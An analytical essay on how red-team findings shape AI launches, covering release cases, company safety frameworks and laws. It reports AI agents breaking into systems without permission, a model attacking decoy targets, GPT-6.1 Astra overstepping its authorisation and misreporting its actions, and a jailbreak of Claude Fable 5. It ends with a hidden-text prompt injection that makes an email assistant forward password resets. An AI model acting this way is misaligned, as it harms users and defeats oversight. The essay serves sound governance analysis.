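*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues, 2023) described a related weakness among AI ethics workers in technology companies, who had to rely on personal influence rather than formal authority in organisations that put products and their performance figures first. Ren and colleagues take three obstacles from that study: ethics work competes with the pressure to launch, its value is hard to express in the numbers a company tracks, and reorganisations break up the relationships that ethics workers depend on. Workers who raised concerns often took high personal risks,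 especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

This study is also qualitative, and it covers ethics workers rather than red teamers, but it suggests that a launch date does more than reduce the time testers have to work. If a tester's influence is personal, each objection may use some of it up. She might keep quiet about a moderate fault in March so that people will listen to her about a serious one in May.

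### Launch dates and the people waiting for a product

Before release, customers don't yet depend on the product. But by the time testing starts, the company may have made promises to partners and investors, booked a venue for the announcement and told its staff when to expect the launch.

OpenAI's leaders had set the date for the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o, and the company invited employees to a launch party before testing of the model had begun, according to a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressed to hurry through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. The testers had one week to complete them. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

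OpenAI gave a milder account. A representative of its preparedness team, which ran the tests, said that a week had been enough, although the timing was "squeezed" and this was not the best way to work. A spokesperson said that the company hadn't cut corners and had held back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work. The representative also said that the team had begun dry runs a few weeks before the launch and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

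In April, the representative had also agreed on a fallback with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This made a bad result much easier to act on, because the company could reject the newer version and still keep its launch date. Other developers could copy the arrangement, provided the older version has actually been tested and is good enough to sell.

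The report mentions no adverse finding, and the employees who complained had expected the model to pass. The 2024 launch is therefore evidence that a fixed date can leave less time for testing, but not that OpenAI overrode a test result to keep the date. Without a reported finding, the case also can't show how one affects a launch.

A short test may also end before testers find serious problems. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* summarises a 2025 Financial Times report that testers had up to six months with GPT-4. A person familiar with the work said that dangerous capabilities were discovered two months in. For OpenAI's latest models in 2025, staff and outside groups had "just days". OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated some of its tests. However, automation helps more with failures that testers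 already know to look for than with dangers that people notice only after weeks of testing.

### Refusing approval and withdrawing a product

A launch is easy to stop if an executive has to approve it, because an executive with doubts can decline to sign. If the company will launch on the planned day unless someone objects, testers have until that day to convince decision-makers not to release the model. A formal power to block the release would help them, but many testers don't have one.

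Testers who report a failure before release are predicting that real users will run into it and that some will be hurt. A product manager can reasonably reply that no customer would spend forty messages coaxing a chatbot into a bad answer. After release, a customer may have done just that and posted the result. The company can then dispute how often the failure happens, but not that it happens. Ren and colleagues similarly say that testers who work only before deployment lack the pressure that media exposure or a public scandal can create. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 only after people had started using it.

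A finding made after release is hardest to dispute when the failure has hurt or embarrassed someone. If an outside researcher gets a released model to break a rule but nobody has suffered, the developer can dispute the finding much as it could have before the launch.

If testers gain influence because a visible failure has hurt users, their finding has become more persuasive, but by then it can prevent less harm.

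### What a delay or a rollback is worth

To take invented figures, suppose testers believe that an unreleased product has a 20% chance of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is 0.2 × $50 million, or $10 million. Adding a filter would remove the risk but delay the launch, at a cost of $6 million, so on these figures the company should accept the delay. If the only fix were a late redesign costing $15 million, the company would spend more than it could expect to save, so it would release the product with the fault.

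Suppose the harm that had a 20% chance of happening begins, and the company can see it. By the time the company understands the problem, $20 million of damage is done and another $30 million can still be avoided. A rollback costs $8 million, so it is clearly worth doing.

| Decision | Cost | Expected harm avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before release | $6 million | $10 million | $4 million |
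| Late redesign before release | $15 million | $10 million | −$5 million |
| Rollback after the harm begins | $8 million | $30 million | $22 million |

The rollback is the easiest of the three to justify, even though it comes too late to prevent two-fifths of the harm. The testers reported the same fault before launch. A company that refused them a redesign in spring may act on that report within a day in summer.

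Timing within development matters just as much. A redesign that would have cost $4 million early in development cost $15 million later, still before release. If the testers had found the fault at the earlier point, the company would have had good reason to pay for the redesign.

The 20% probability is the least reliable number in the calculation. The delay breaks even at 12% and the late redesign at 30%. A product manager who estimates the probability at 10% will oppose both, while a tester who estimates it at 35% will consider either worthwhile. Both can be sincere, and a few weeks of testing will rarely show whose estimate is right.

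The calculation also treats the delay and the rollback as separate decisions, although a company can plan for a rollback when it decides whether to delay. If it releases the product and is ready to roll back after the first $20 million of harm, a bad outcome costs $28 million, including the $8 million rollback. At a 20% chance of that outcome, releasing the product has an expected cost of $5.6 million, slightly less than the $6 million delay. A company that trusts its ability to withdraw a product therefore has less reason to listen to testers before launch.

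This reasoning is uncomfortable because users may bear most of the first $20 million in losses. The example includes everyone's losses, but a company may count only its own. If it expects to pay for half of any harm and has no plan to roll back, its expected loss from releasing is $5 million, and even the delay doesn't look worth the cost.

Some effects, such as a death or the loss of a customer's trust, have no agreed price. A delay can also harm people who would have benefited from the product, and a rollback can break software that customers have built on it. A company cannot effectively roll back a model once its weights are published, so the argument for delaying or redesigning such a model before release is much stronger.

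### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has linked several changes in GPT-6 Astra's release to test results. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and internal evaluations run over the previous few days. The announcement came 27 days before Astra's release. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

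Further tests strengthened the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the benchmark's material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

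The findings affected both the timing of Astra's release and what customers received. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. Besides restricting the advanced cybersecurity functions, it made the model more cautious with accounts it considered risky. The company warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work and cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run.

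Other tests helped the launch. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation the agents had been working on and added decoy targets, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI used this result, among others, to argue that Astra was its best aligned model so far. AISI's supply-chain tests were less favorable, and most of their results came out after the launch.

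Not all of that summer's delays came from what testers found in Astra. The two-week pause in training followed the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. In August, OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also said its expanded monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. Outsiders can't easily tell how many weeks Astra's own test results added.

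These findings were easier to act on than the flaw in the weather software. OpenAI had defined in advance what counted as Critical, and it could restrict one set of functions while selling the rest of the product. The findings were also about the model's capabilities, and a company is less embarrassed to announce that its new model is dangerously capable than that it is deceitful.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

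OpenAI had planned to bring its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but on 28 September it said that it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose its actions.

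The model had improved in other ways. Jain said it was less inclined to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, but OpenAI judged that this didn't make up for its failings. A model that keeps going when a task is difficult may also keep going when it should stop and ask.

A pre-release finding stopped this launch, in conditions that unusually favored the argument that early findings have more influence. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than four weeks, so customers lost only an upgrade they had never tried. The older model also gave testers a point of comparison. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over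 Safety Concerns*. It is much simpler to argue that a model is worse than the one already on sale than to argue that it is too dangerous to sell. OpenAI also had a replacement soon, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks later.

The launch did not go ahead as planned, even though OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company has often presented new products, was to begin the next day.

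But recent events also helped the testers. Since July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the company had disclosed that its agents had reached government websites and other systems without permission. It had paused training of some of its most capable models, and its chief executive had backed calls for slower development. After these events, a finding that the next model tended to exceed its authority would have been hard to dismiss. The same test scores might have had less effect a year earlier. Failures the public has already seen can therefore add weight to a pre-release finding about a different model.

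The public evidence for this is thin and consists mainly of Jain's remarks to a newspaper. Test results were the stated reason for shelving the model, but the remarks don't identify the two evaluations or establish how far the model fell short.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own teams had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak.

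Three days after the launch, the government imposed export controls on both models. The order barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

The cause was apparently a finding made after release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had gotten past Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. This account of the government's reasons comes mostly from Anthropic, and the letter Anthropic received gave no specific details of the concern. An Amazon spokesman would say only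 that governments often ask the company about security risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but denied that it mattered much. When it gave other models the same task, all of them, including its own smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases of frontier models.

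Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it had some outside support. It had shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security. She said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Anthropic also argued that its safeguards were designed to tolerate a breach of this kind. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. On this view, the Amazon researchers had got only requests of this kind past the classifiers. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding.

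Anthropic could still change the product after release, but the repair took about two weeks, and customers had no access to the model during that time. If the researchers had reported the same technique a week before launch, Anthropic could have added the classifier in advance or postponed the release by a few days. It might also have done nothing, since it considered the behaviour harmless.

The suspension does not fit well with the claim that findings lose their power at release. Thousands of hours of earlier testing had supported the model's release, but within three days of launch, a finding that the developer considered minor led to its withdrawal from all users. The withdrawal was quick because a government ordered it. The researchers had influence because of who heard about their work, and if Anthropic and Moussouris are right, that influence was out of proportion to the danger. The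 case is a poor example for testers who want companies to act on serious findings and leave trivial ones alone.

The episode also led Anthropic to promise government testers expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work with them. Fortune (2026) interpreted this as an attempt to avoid similar trouble with future releases. The promise applies to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so a routine update might still be released without a government test.

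## Who has the authority to stop or reverse a release

The Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards could not withdraw the model, but the government that learned of their report could. Inside a company, too, the effect of a finding depends on the authority of the testers or the people they tell.

### Four powers on the eve of a launch

Suppose a company plans to release a coding agent at ten tomorrow morning. At eight this evening, a tester asks the agent to tidy one folder, and it deletes files in another. She runs the task 200 more times, and the agent makes the same mistake in six of those runs, but she doesn't yet know why.

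If she can only advise, she writes this up and sends it to the product manager. He might postpone the launch, decide that a 3% failure rate is tolerable in a first version, or not see the message until morning. He doesn't have to answer her, and the launch goes ahead unless he stops it.

If the tester can escalate, she can take the finding to someone above him, perhaps the head of safety, who has to read it and reply. The head of safety may care less about the launch date. But they have only fourteen hours to understand a fault that even the tester can't explain, and if nobody has decided by ten, the company releases the agent anyway.

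If a tester has the power to block a launch until overruled, filing a finding stops the launch, and it stays stopped until a senior executive signs to let it continue. The executive may sign quickly, and may be right to. But the signature is a risk acceptance, so if the fault later causes customers to lose their files, the company can find out who knew about it and why that person thought it acceptable.

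If the tester has a veto, nobody in the company can release the agent until she, or a body she belongs to, is satisfied. This protects customers best if she is right, but the deletions might come from a mistake in her test setup. She would also get much of the blame for a customer's lost files and little for a week's delay, so she has a reason to refuse too often. Executives know this and may respond by appointing more agreeable testers or giving them less to test.

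For a fault like this one, a block that a named executive can lift seems the best of the four. It makes delay the default without leaving the final decision to someone who sees only one of the downsides. The case for a veto is stronger when a company is about to publish a model's weights, because it can reconsider a refusal the following week but can't undo the release.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

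The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. The deleted files and the flattery in GPT-4o would probably fall outside it. For a model within its scope, OpenAI staff run automated evaluations and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group judges whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability, or asks for deeper tests such as red teaming. If the model has reached that level, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well the protections work and how much risk remains.

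The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or recommend additional ones. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which in the framework's words does not have the ability to "filibuster". The group therefore cannot block a release, even if its members are still debating it.

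Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms and leadership can reappoint them, so a member who repeatedly recommends delay might wonder whether this will affect her reappointment. Outsiders couldn't easily check whether it had, because OpenAI did not name the members in the framework, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an April 2025 report.

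OpenAI's board of directors sits above the chief executive and can reverse a decision and order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair of the committee in September 2024, when OpenAI also announced that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was no longer a member. The board's power to reverse decisions is the closest thing to a veto in OpenAI's rules, but the rules don't require the board to approve each launch, so it has to step in to use that power.

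The OpenAI leaders who want to launch a model also make the final decision about whether its safeguards are sufficient, even though some of the company's rules look like automatic blocks. A model with "High" capability must have sufficient safeguards before release, and under the *Frontier Governance Framework* OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The company also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, which puts the burden of proof on those who want fewer safeguards. The rules still help testers, who can point to a written commitment instead of relying on their own judgement.

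OpenAI records the reports that go to the advisory group and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. The company also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. Neither framework specifically requires the chief executive to explain in writing why he rejected a recommendation, though that explanation would probably be the most useful record after an accident.

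OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework* to cover training as well as release. The company did not say who could stop a training run or a launch over the chief executive's objection, either in that announcement or in its September proposal on safety documentation.

### Anthropic's policy and its pause pledge

Anthropic first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The policy required safeguards for dangerous levels of capability, and the company pledged to pause development if it couldn't provide them. The May 2025 version also committed Anthropic to having a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive responsible for carrying out the policy. This officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model could be released. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term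 Benefit Trust, but they didn't need the trust's consent. The trust is a group of outsiders who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of the company's directors.

That version also covered cases where a model needed stronger safeguards that were not yet ready. Anthropic would then act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until those safeguards were ready. A tester who found the safeguards inadequate could therefore expect Anthropic to respond, but not necessarily by halting the release.

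On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which removed the unconditional pledge to pause. The company no longer promises to stop when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. In April, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, according to the version history in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026).

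People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter discusses an earlier essay about such policies, which describes companies promising to delay development if the necessary protections aren't ready. The commenter concedes that the essay doesn't explicitly promise that a company would pause alone, but argues that it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for when other companies carry on.

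Anthropic's reason has some merit. If its model is a month ahead of a competitor's and it pauses for six months, the public may get the competitor's model instead, with weaker safeguards. But every developer can say the same about its competitors, and if they all do, none pauses. The exception is also most likely to apply when competition is closest, which is when executives are under the most pressure to ignore a finding. Under the old pledge, a tester could ask whether the company had met its own condition. Now she may also have to persuade executives that pausing is worthwhile when their competitors haven't paused.

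OpenAI has a narrower exception, which lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions wouldn't stop a determined chief executive, but critics could check whether OpenAI had met them.

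A pledge tied to a capability threshold also works only if someone can tell whether a model has crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. As the evidence becomes less clear, the people who interpret it have more say over whether a release is stopped.

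Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports covering all its deployed models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap that sets out its safety goals. Version 3.2 of the company's policy, from April, lets the trustees request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, and requires the company to brief them regularly. The trustees have more ways to learn about a danger, but their strongest power to act on it is still replacing directors.

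### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without adequate protection. If a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case and makes the model generally available only after an "appropriate" governance function finds the case adequate. Formally, this lets the governance function block a launch. The February 2025 version named Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of bodies that might approve a response. It is less clear which body would prevail if two of them disagreed.

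Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025, staff send capability assessments and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance. These officers or their delegates decide whether to approve the model. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce.

Microsoft also had a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, which was supposed to approve certain models before release. In 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without getting the board's approval first. Microsoft initially denied this and then confirmed it. The board had the formal power to block a release, but this was little use if a product team could start a test with real users without telling the board. A company can avoid this problem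 by having its release software block a model from reaching users until the right person has approved it.

| Company | Who receives results and recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | What the company records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board of directors | Reports, the group's reasoning and a justification for the remaining risk |
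| Anthropic, May 2025 rules | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer receive the Capability Report, with internal and sometimes external feedback | The same two executives | Board, through its ordinary powers; the trust had to be told | Capability Report, feedback and the decision |
| Google DeepMind | Governance bodies receive the safety case | The "appropriate" governance body | No named person or body | Safety case, which the company updates after release |
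| Microsoft | Staff recommend to the executives responsible for AI governance | Those executives or their delegates | Board oversight, with no specific procedure for a launch | Capability assessments, safeguards and the recommendation |

At all four companies, executives or bodies that answer to them decide whether to launch a model. None of these policies gives the red team a veto.

### Withdrawing or restricting a model in use

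The people who approve a launch are often not the first to act when something goes wrong afterwards. OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a customer complaint, a regulator or the press. Under the company's incident response plan, staff then assess how serious it is, and response teams investigate and try to contain it.

A clear advantage of giving this authority to an incident team is that the team has no decision to defend, whereas the person who approved a launch last week may be slow to believe it was a mistake. But the measures for containing an incident differ in scale. A junior employee might suspend one abusive account alone, while turning off a feature affects every customer who uses it and a rollback affects everyone. If the response team can suspend accounts but needs the chief executive's approval for a rollback, it can handle small incidents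 itself but must escalate large ones.

OpenAI has given its staff more authority over its research systems. Its new monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If these teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A system called Control Room can then stop further model outputs within 35 seconds of receiving the command, according to ITHome. It is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research project has no shutdown mechanism of its own.

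The same 30-minute rule would be much harder to apply to a product with millions of users, because a false alarm would interrupt hospitals and businesses as well as researchers. A company could still agree on some of the conditions in advance. OpenAI already documents what would undermine its justification for releasing a model. For each of those conditions, it could name someone with the authority to restrict the model without permission from whoever approved the launch. For the coding agent, for example, the company could decide that the engineer on call turns off the agent's ability to delete anything if three customers report files deleted outside the chosen folder. The product manager could argue for restoring it the next day.

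### Testers who report outside the product line

A tester's manager sets her priorities, reviews her work and decides on her promotion. If her manager is the product manager, she has to tell the person responsible for the launch that it should wait. Ren and colleagues described a project in which a boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. A tester on that project might have found it easier to refuse if she had reported to someone else.

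Other industries have made this change after disasters. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In September 2019, Boeing's directors recommended that engineers throughout the company report to the chief engineer instead of to business unit heads, so that safety concerns could reach senior leaders without passing through managers with delivery targets.

Separating testers from developers also causes problems. A tester in another department may not know that the product team has changed the agent's file permissions, and may spend a day attacking a version that no longer exists. Developers who see her as an inspector may stop mentioning the parts that worry them. She may also hear about a design too late for it to be fixed easily. Ren and colleagues found the opposite problem among testers who worked closely with developers and began to think like them, so putting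 everyone in one team isn't a solution either.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

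A specialist who works daily with the people building a model's hacking abilities will probably understand those abilities better than a central team could. Reporting to the head of safety also keeps her outside the product teams' chain of command. However, Constantin points out that no single team now has a complete view of the risks, which matters when a danger combines two fields. For example, the cybersecurity lead might consider a model's hacking skills manageable as long as people can monitor it, while another lead knows that the model has become better at hiding its reasoning. Under the new arrangement, the job of connecting these two findings presumably falls to Jain or the Safety Advisory Group.

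A company can get many of the benefits of both arrangements if testers sit with the developers and attend design meetings but report to a manager outside the product line, who reviews their work and hears their objections. The product manager could then no longer end an argument by reassigning a tester, though testers would still face some pressure, since colleagues can make life unpleasant without controlling anyone's pay.

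Companies also let employees report concerns without going through their managers. At OpenAI, any employee can report a possible violation of the *Preparedness Framework*, and the company promises to track and investigate it. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting violations and preventing retaliation, which lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation before making a formal complaint. These channels are more useful when a manager has broken a rule than when a tester disagrees with a manager who has followed the rules, for example about a 3% failure rate.

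### The three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk into three lines, a model that the Institute of Internal Auditors helped to popularise. The first line is the people who do the work and manage its risks. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who set standards and challenge the first line. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

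In an AI company, the researchers and product managers who build the coding agent would be the first line, testing it themselves and fixing the problems they found. A central safety team would be the second line. It would decide which tests the agent had to pass, attack it independently and, ideally, have the power to block the launch. The auditors would review past decisions rather than attack the agent. They might choose ten past launches and ask, for each blocking finding, who lifted the block, when, why and whether that person had the authority. If they found that the same executive had lifted nine blocks on the night before launch, they would tell the board.

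A red team can belong to either of the first two lines, and companies sometimes confuse the two. If the product manager runs the red team, its tests are part of building the product well, but they can't also count as the independent check.

The European Union's code of practice for developers of advanced AI models, published in July 2025, similarly separates responsibility for owning a risk, for supporting and monitoring its management, and for giving assurance that the process works. A board or similar body oversees all three. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary have this oversight role for EU purposes, and OpenAI also conducts ongoing legal and compliance reviews of its risk management. Microsoft subjects its framework to independent internal audit as well as board oversight.

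Anthropic's first review of its own policy shows why independent assurance is valuable. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Because Anthropic made both decisions itself, outsiders can't tell whether it learned from the lapses or just made its own rules easier to meet, though its explanation is plausible and many companies would have disclosed nothing. An auditor who answered to the board could have given a second opinion.

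Critics of the three-lines model warn that developers may take fewer precautions because they expect the safety team to catch mistakes, while the safety team assumes that auditors will notice anything it misses. Many banks had three lines before the 2008 financial crisis and still took disastrous risks. AI companies also have a shortage of people who can judge a frontier model, and using some of them as auditors leaves fewer to test it. A small developer might do better to hire an outside auditor occasionally than to build an audit department.

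### Duties under European law

None of the company rules so far would help a tester if the chief executive and the board both ignored her. The law can give someone outside their control the power to stop or reverse a release, but as of December 2026 it mostly requires developers to test, document and report.

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed a separate set of duties, which cover "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

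Under the Act, developers must carry out and document adversarial testing of these models. They can show that they comply by following a more detailed, voluntary code of practice. Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the code assesses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable and sends a report to the EU's AI Office. It must also give its evaluation teams adequate time. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. A developer can allow less, but would have to argue that it was enough. Signatories must generally also involve independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

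The company doesn't need the AI Office to approve the report before the launch. The law ensures that a finding reaches a regulator, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

The duties continue after release. Developers who follow the code must send a first report within two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days for a death. For other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, they have 15 days. OpenAI says it will also update its own report if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or further training.

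European law gives the Commission more power to reverse a release than to prevent one. Once a model is on the market, the Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models with open weights, the power to prevent a release may matter more, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

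### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the first requirement, which gives the framework legal force that an ordinary company policy doesn't have. If the chief executive released a model in violation of the framework, the company could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million as well as criticism.

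After release, developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and pass their reports to officers and directors at least every three months. A tester whose manager ignores her therefore has a legal route to the board, but it could take far longer than the fourteen hours before her launch.

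In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro, and blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations that a court may reject, but the case could still make written warnings more powerful. Managers who know that a state's lawyers may read a tester's report have a reason to answer it properly. They also have a reason to prefer that testers not put their warnings in writing.

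New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Developers will then have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California's general deadline. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could then have challenged a developer for the launch itself, not just for failing to disclose or report. Lawmakers removed this prohibition from the final version after negotiations with the governor.

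### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The controls and the auditor resemble the second and third lines of defence, with the board committee above them. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that abandoned it would not be fined, though it would risk embarrassment and the government's displeasure.

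The accord has already had some effect. When OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators in November, it said the assessments also supported its commitments under the accord, ITPro reported. The evaluators can examine unreleased models and publish reports, but OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the agreements plausibly meet OpenAI's commitments under the accord. But he argues that they fall short of Altman's earlier pledge, on 12 September, to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not the pledge, which thezvi reads as a sign that the company may be retreating to the weaker promise, though he hopes he is wrong and that the first agreements will lead to something stronger. Nobody outside the company can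 compel it to keep either promise. A board committee set up under the accord could at least ask why OpenAI had chosen the weaker one, and the board can overrule the chief executive.

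## What it takes for a finding to be accepted

Executives with the power to stop a launch will use it only if they believe the testers. Before that happens, a finding usually has to get through five steps:

1. Someone other than the tester reproduces the failure.
2. The testers and the product team agree on how severe it is.
3. One named person takes responsibility for it.
4. That person gets it repaired, or someone with the authority to do so records a risk acceptance.
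5. A tester attacks the repaired version again.

### One finding, before launch and after it

Suppose a company is three weeks from releasing an assistant that reads and answers email. A tester sends it a message containing an instruction to forward any password-reset email to an outside address. The instruction is in white text on a white background, so the user can't see it, but the assistant can still read it. The assistant obeys in four of 40 attempts.

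An engineer tries the attack ten times, fails each time and marks the report "cannot reproduce". But if the attack works 10% of the time, all ten attempts will fail about 35% of the time, so his result is weak evidence against the report. He would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack work once. He may also be using a newer checkpoint than the tester did. The tester can prevent much of this confusion by attaching the exact email, the model version, the settings and the logs of all 40 attempts, including the 36 that failed.

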